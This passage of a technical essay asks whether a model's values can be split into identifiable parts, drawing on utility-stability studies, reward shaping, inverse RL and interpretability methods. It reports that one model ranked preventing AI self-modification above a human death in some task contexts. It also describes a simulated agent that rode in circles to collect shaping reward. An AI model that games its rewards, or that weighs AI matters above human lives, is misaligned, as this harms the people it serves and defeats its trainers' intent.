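In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) question how stable the utilities are. They repeated the procedure with 50 outcomes and five models, but presented the choices as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47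 times as large in one task as in another. Some ratios changed much more, but those changes are hard to interpret because a ratio is unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero.

The instability was greatest for some of the outcomes that matter most for safety. While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur. It did so for two regions while writing a video script and for none in the other settings. Asking the question without any task often gave outlying results too. A fitted utility therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and even the total we would like to divide into separate values can change with the prompt.

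*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines a related use of language models, in which they turn a person's description of their preferences into numbers. If the numbers came from one stable utility in dollars, the difference between a model's values for two offers would equal the compensation it gives when asked to compare them directly. The judgments are not consistent in this way.

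A utility that predicts a model's choices may also have little influence on its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices correctly. They then gave each model writing and translation tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the models were instead urged to do their best, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement.

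## Can behaviour or interventions decide between rival decompositions?

Zhou and Ackerman's competitions tested whether a model acts on a fitted total. No test of behaviour can distinguish between two ways of dividing the same total, such as 3a + b and 2s + d, because both predict the same choices. For an agent that acts over many steps, behaviour often does not determine even the total.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

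In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, to maximise its total reward. Later rewards may count for less, in which case each is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the total the agent can expect from there on. AlphaZero's value head estimates this kind of value, with one reward at the end of the game.

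Trainers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from state x to state y has the form

γΦ(y) − Φ(x),

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

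Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the example of a bicycle on a road with four places in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. Every move forward or back has a reward of −1, except the move from the fourth place to the goal, which has a reward of 100. If a trainer adds 3 to the reward for each move forward, the bicycle gets 2 for moving forward and −1 for moving back, so it can gain 1 with every round trip and has no reason to finish. In a similar case, a simulated bicycle in a 1998 experiment learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

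With a potential that rises by 3 from each place to the next, the bicycle can't gain extra reward by going back and forth, because it loses 3 whenever it returns. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. They change the value of each place but not the ranking of the routes from it. If the potential is zero at the goal, the new value of each place is its old value minus its potential, V − Φ.

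| Place | Value with the original rewards | Potential | Value with the extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | −9 | 106 |
| Second | 98 | −6 | 104 |
| Third | 99 | −3 | 102 |
| Fourth | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The best policy under either set of rewards is to ride straight to the goal, but the values rise along the way under one set and fall under the other.

Shaping rewards can also remove a term from an additive value function. Suppose an agent revises a text over many steps, and the value of a draft with accuracy a and brevity b is 3a + b. If we add shaping rewards with the potential Φ = 3a, the value becomes b. An observer who saw only the revisions couldn't tell whether the agent's value function gave accuracy a large weight or none. Watching the agent learn may not help either, because Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without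 them whose initial value estimates include the potential.

### How much better data can fix

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that get a bonus for varying their choices. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its policy gives more information than a list of best actions would. Even so, the paper proves that in a fixed environment, for any value function we choose, exactly one reward function produces both that value function and the observed policy.

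With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because its 4 probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 numbers needed to determine the reward function are the values of the states.

If two agents have the same rewards but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, their policies together usually determine the rewards up to a constant. In the bicycle example, an agent with γ = 0 cares only about its next reward. Under the original rewards, it is indifferent between forward and back from the second or third place, since both give −1. Under the shaped rewards, it prefers forward, which gives 2, to back, which gives −4.

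The key assumption is that both agents have the same rewards and that we know how they otherwise differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that if we get the discount factors wrong, the true reward may not be among those that fit the agents' behaviour. In its experiments with many agents, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so we can sometimes detect a wrong assumption about them from the data.

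In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an unlimited supply of several kinds of data would leave undetermined about the reward function. In the table, a run is a complete sequence of steps from a starting state, and "noisy" means a judge makes more mistakes when two totals are closer.

| Data from one environment | What stays open about the reward |
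|---|---|
| All the best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps no run can reach |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same, and the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Mistakes are useful here because their frequency shows how far apart two totals are. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order.

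As Skalse and colleagues stress, it does no harm that behaviour leaves the reward partly undetermined if every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same decisions. In a new environment, however, those rewards can lead to different decisions. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chances. Rewards of 4 and 0 for the outcomes average 2, as do rewards of 2 and 2, or 100 and −96, so behaviour that depends only on the average can't distinguish these pairs. If a new environment makes the first outcome certain, the action is worth 4, 2 or 100, depending on which pair is correct.

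The best of these data almost determine the total value, but none of them determines how it divides into parts. We would have to look inside the network to find that out.

### What an ablation holds fixed

In an ablation, a researcher removes some quantity from the representation h and runs the rest of the network to see what changes. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to h instead. Both interventions seem to test a single direction.

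An answer with accuracy a = 2 and brevity b = 1 scores 7 under V = 3a + b. If we ablate one unit of accuracy and hold brevity fixed, the answer moves to a = 1 and b = 1, and the score falls by 3. If we instead hold the sum s = a + b fixed, the answer moves to a = 1 and b = 2, and the score falls by 2. These drops are the coefficients of a in two descriptions of the same function, 3a + b and 2a + s.

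We measured accuracy the same way in both ablations, but we moved h in the direction (−1, 0) in the first and (−1, 1) in the second. This direction depends on which other coordinates we use, so an ablation tests a whole coordinate system.

Researchers often subtract the component of h along a chosen direction, which avoids having to state the other coordinates. This holds fixed everything perpendicular to that direction, and what counts as perpendicular again depends on the units. Removing s from the answer above gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, with a score of 1. If we first measure brevity in units a third as large, as in the earlier example of principal components, removing s gives a = −0.7 and b = 0.7, with a score of −1.4, although the sum of a and b is again zero.

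Interventions still give useful information when we describe them by what we did to h. Adding a vector v changes a linear score by w·v, whichever coordinates we use. Such a test can also show that a probe detects something that doesn't affect the score. For example, moving h along (1, −3) leaves V unchanged, even if a probe reads a familiar concept from that direction.

If V is curved, ablating two quantities separately and then together can rule out some coordinates. For V = a³ + b³, the same answer scores 9. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 8, setting b to zero lowers it by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 9, the sum of the separate losses. In the coordinates s and d, the separate losses are 9 and 2.25, which add up to 11.25, but the joint loss is 9. This ablation test is another form of the mixed-difference test, so it can't narrow down the basis of a linear V.

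### Counting the explanations of one small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the steps of its internal computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests rule out all but one explanation. They chose networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several arrangements of logic gates compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and outputs 1 if either holds.

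The researchers tried two common strategies. In the first, they searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right output by themselves. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each unit. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interventions had the effects expected under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

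They then trained many such networks with different random seeds. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

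These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one unit. But the XOR network passed the tests for two incompatible algorithms, which is enough to show that the tests don't identify the computation. It is less clear how far the result extends to large models. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

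Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to let us predict and control the network, so several explanations can be good at once. Classical mechanics, for example, has two standard formulations that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. This reply is reasonable if we want to steer a reward model, but accepting it means giving up the claim that one list of values is the model's own.

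They also consider preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one candidate. They doubt, too, that needing one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The second strategy uses interventions from causal abstraction, where a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as making the matching change to the algorithm's variables. The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from another input, and compares the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange accuracy is the share of outputs that match.

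Because a variable may not correspond to particular units, the researcher first applies an invertible alignment map to the hidden state and swaps coordinates of the result. In the standard method, the map is a rotation or reflection that training has fitted to the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

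- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some hidden state in each layer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the hidden state still contains the whole input, so a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself by reading the input from the state and sending each swapped state to one that produces the required output.

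Sutter and his co-authors trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. Nonlinear maps reached more than 80% even on networks with random weights.

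The experiments also used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each test sentence introduced two people and ended just before the name of the one who receives something. Only the two larger models learned to supply the name. Yet nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for the task with all the models, and did so perfectly for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

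Restricted maps are still useful, because a linear map can distinguish a model that has learned a task from one that hasn't. On the same model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. However, the maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the choice of map with which operations on a network can count as evidence for an algorithm. On this view, a restriction on the allowed maps is part of the claim and needs a defence. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known as of August 2025 to store a causal variable nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences had done so. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear storage stronger,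 and they have no principle for deciding how complex a map may be.

Restricting the map to linear functions still doesn't separate rival linear decompositions. For the answers (2, 1) and (1, 3), replacing the first answer's accuracy with the second's gives (1, 1), and both the network and the formula 3a + b give 4. Replacing the first answer's sum with the second's while keeping its difference gives s = 4 and d = 1, and both the network and the formula 2s + d give 9. Both formulas have an interchange accuracy of 100%, and the map between them is linear.

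### Changing the rewards, the situations or the seed

Other kinds of evidence could favour one decomposition, but only with an added assumption. Suppose a developer retrains a reward model after doubling the credit for accuracy, and the score changes from 3a + b to 6a + b. Only the weight on a has changed. But if the same score is written using s = a + b and d = a − b, it changes from 2s + d to 3.5s + 2.5d, so both weights have changed. The result favours a and b as the model's real parts only if we assume that the retraining changed just one part.

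But the developer chose to change the credit for accuracy. If they had added credit for overall quality s instead, the score would have become 4a + 2b, which is 3s + d, and only one weight in the other list would have changed. Running both experiments would favour a third list, a and s, because the score starts as 2a + s and each experiment changes only one of its weights.

Any n independent changes to a linear readout define n coordinates in which each change affects only one weight, so finding such coordinates is not by itself evidence for a decomposition. It would be evidence if many more than n changes, not designed around a particular list, each affected only one weight in the same n coordinates. This also assumes that retraining leaves h unchanged. If h changes too, we must match the old coordinates with the new ones before comparing weights.

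Checking whether edits carry over to new situations is a more useful test of the total. Suppose every answer in a study is exactly as accurate as it is brief, so a = b. Then 3a + b, 4a and 2s all give the same scores. For a new answer with a = 1 and b = 3, they give 6, 4 and 8, so an edit based on the wrong formula will have the wrong effect. Sutter and his co-authors found a failure of this kind when they trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and got low interchange accuracy on another. The test works only if quantities that varied together in the old situations vary separately in the new ones. Like any test of the total, it can't distinguish 3a + b from 2s + d.

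Stability under retraining is evidence for a decomposition only if the agreement between runs doesn't come from the method, as it can with VAEs. For example, a researcher who always picked the sparsest of the 85 XOR circuits might get the same kind of circuit from every seed.

### Decomposing the weights

An SAE looks for features of a layer's activations, but these may differ from the features the model uses. Some researchers therefore decompose the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that training encodes all of a network's mechanisms in its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds that activation-based methods have not provided a canonical way to split a model into reusable mechanisms.

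Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the earliest version, which estimates how much each part matters for an input, runs the network with only the few that matter most, and trains the parts to reproduce the original output. A penalty keeps each part simple.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their parts are matrices of rank one, each of which reads one direction and writes to one other. The method has four aims:

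- The parts, with a small remainder, add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible are needed for each input.
- Removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output the same.
- Each part does as little as possible.

The third aim rules out many explanations that would pass a weaker test. A circuit in the XOR study only had to work when everything outside it was absent. Here, the needed parts must also work when any combination of the other parts is present. Two parts that cancel each other could be removed together without changing the output, but they count as needed if removing just one changes it. Training can't cover every combination, so it uses random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

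The method could use up to 38,912 parts but used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. When the researchers varied the limit from half to four times its original value, the number of parts in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation, used more features roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The method's stable count is encouraging because dictionary size is one of the arbitrary choices that affect an SAE's features.

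The parts meet the third aim only in a limited sense. With parts removed at random, the decomposed model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When the researchers searched for damaging combinations of removals, the divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, but then someone has to decide how much resistance is enough. They also note that calling the parts the network's true mechanisms assumes that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms.

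Weight-based decomposition has an advantage for the basis problem. If we change the basis of h and adjust the weights to compensate, each part changes with the weights and has the same effect on the output as before. The four aims therefore don't depend on the network's arbitrary axes, except through a penalty on the size of the remainder.

For a linear readout, however, the result depends on the data. The weights (3, 1) already form a rank-one matrix, so they can stay whole. They can also be split into (3, 0) + (0, 1), which correspond to accuracy and brevity, or into (2, 2) + (1, −1), which correspond to s and d.

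If every answer has some accuracy or some brevity but not both, the split into accuracy and brevity needs one part per answer, and the split into s and d needs two. Leaving the weights unsplit also takes one part per answer, but the method penalises parts that are needed very often, so it selects the split into accuracy and brevity. If every answer has some of both, each split needs two parts per answer and the unsplit weights need only one. The method would then return a single part, 3a + b, and report one value where a reader might have expected two.
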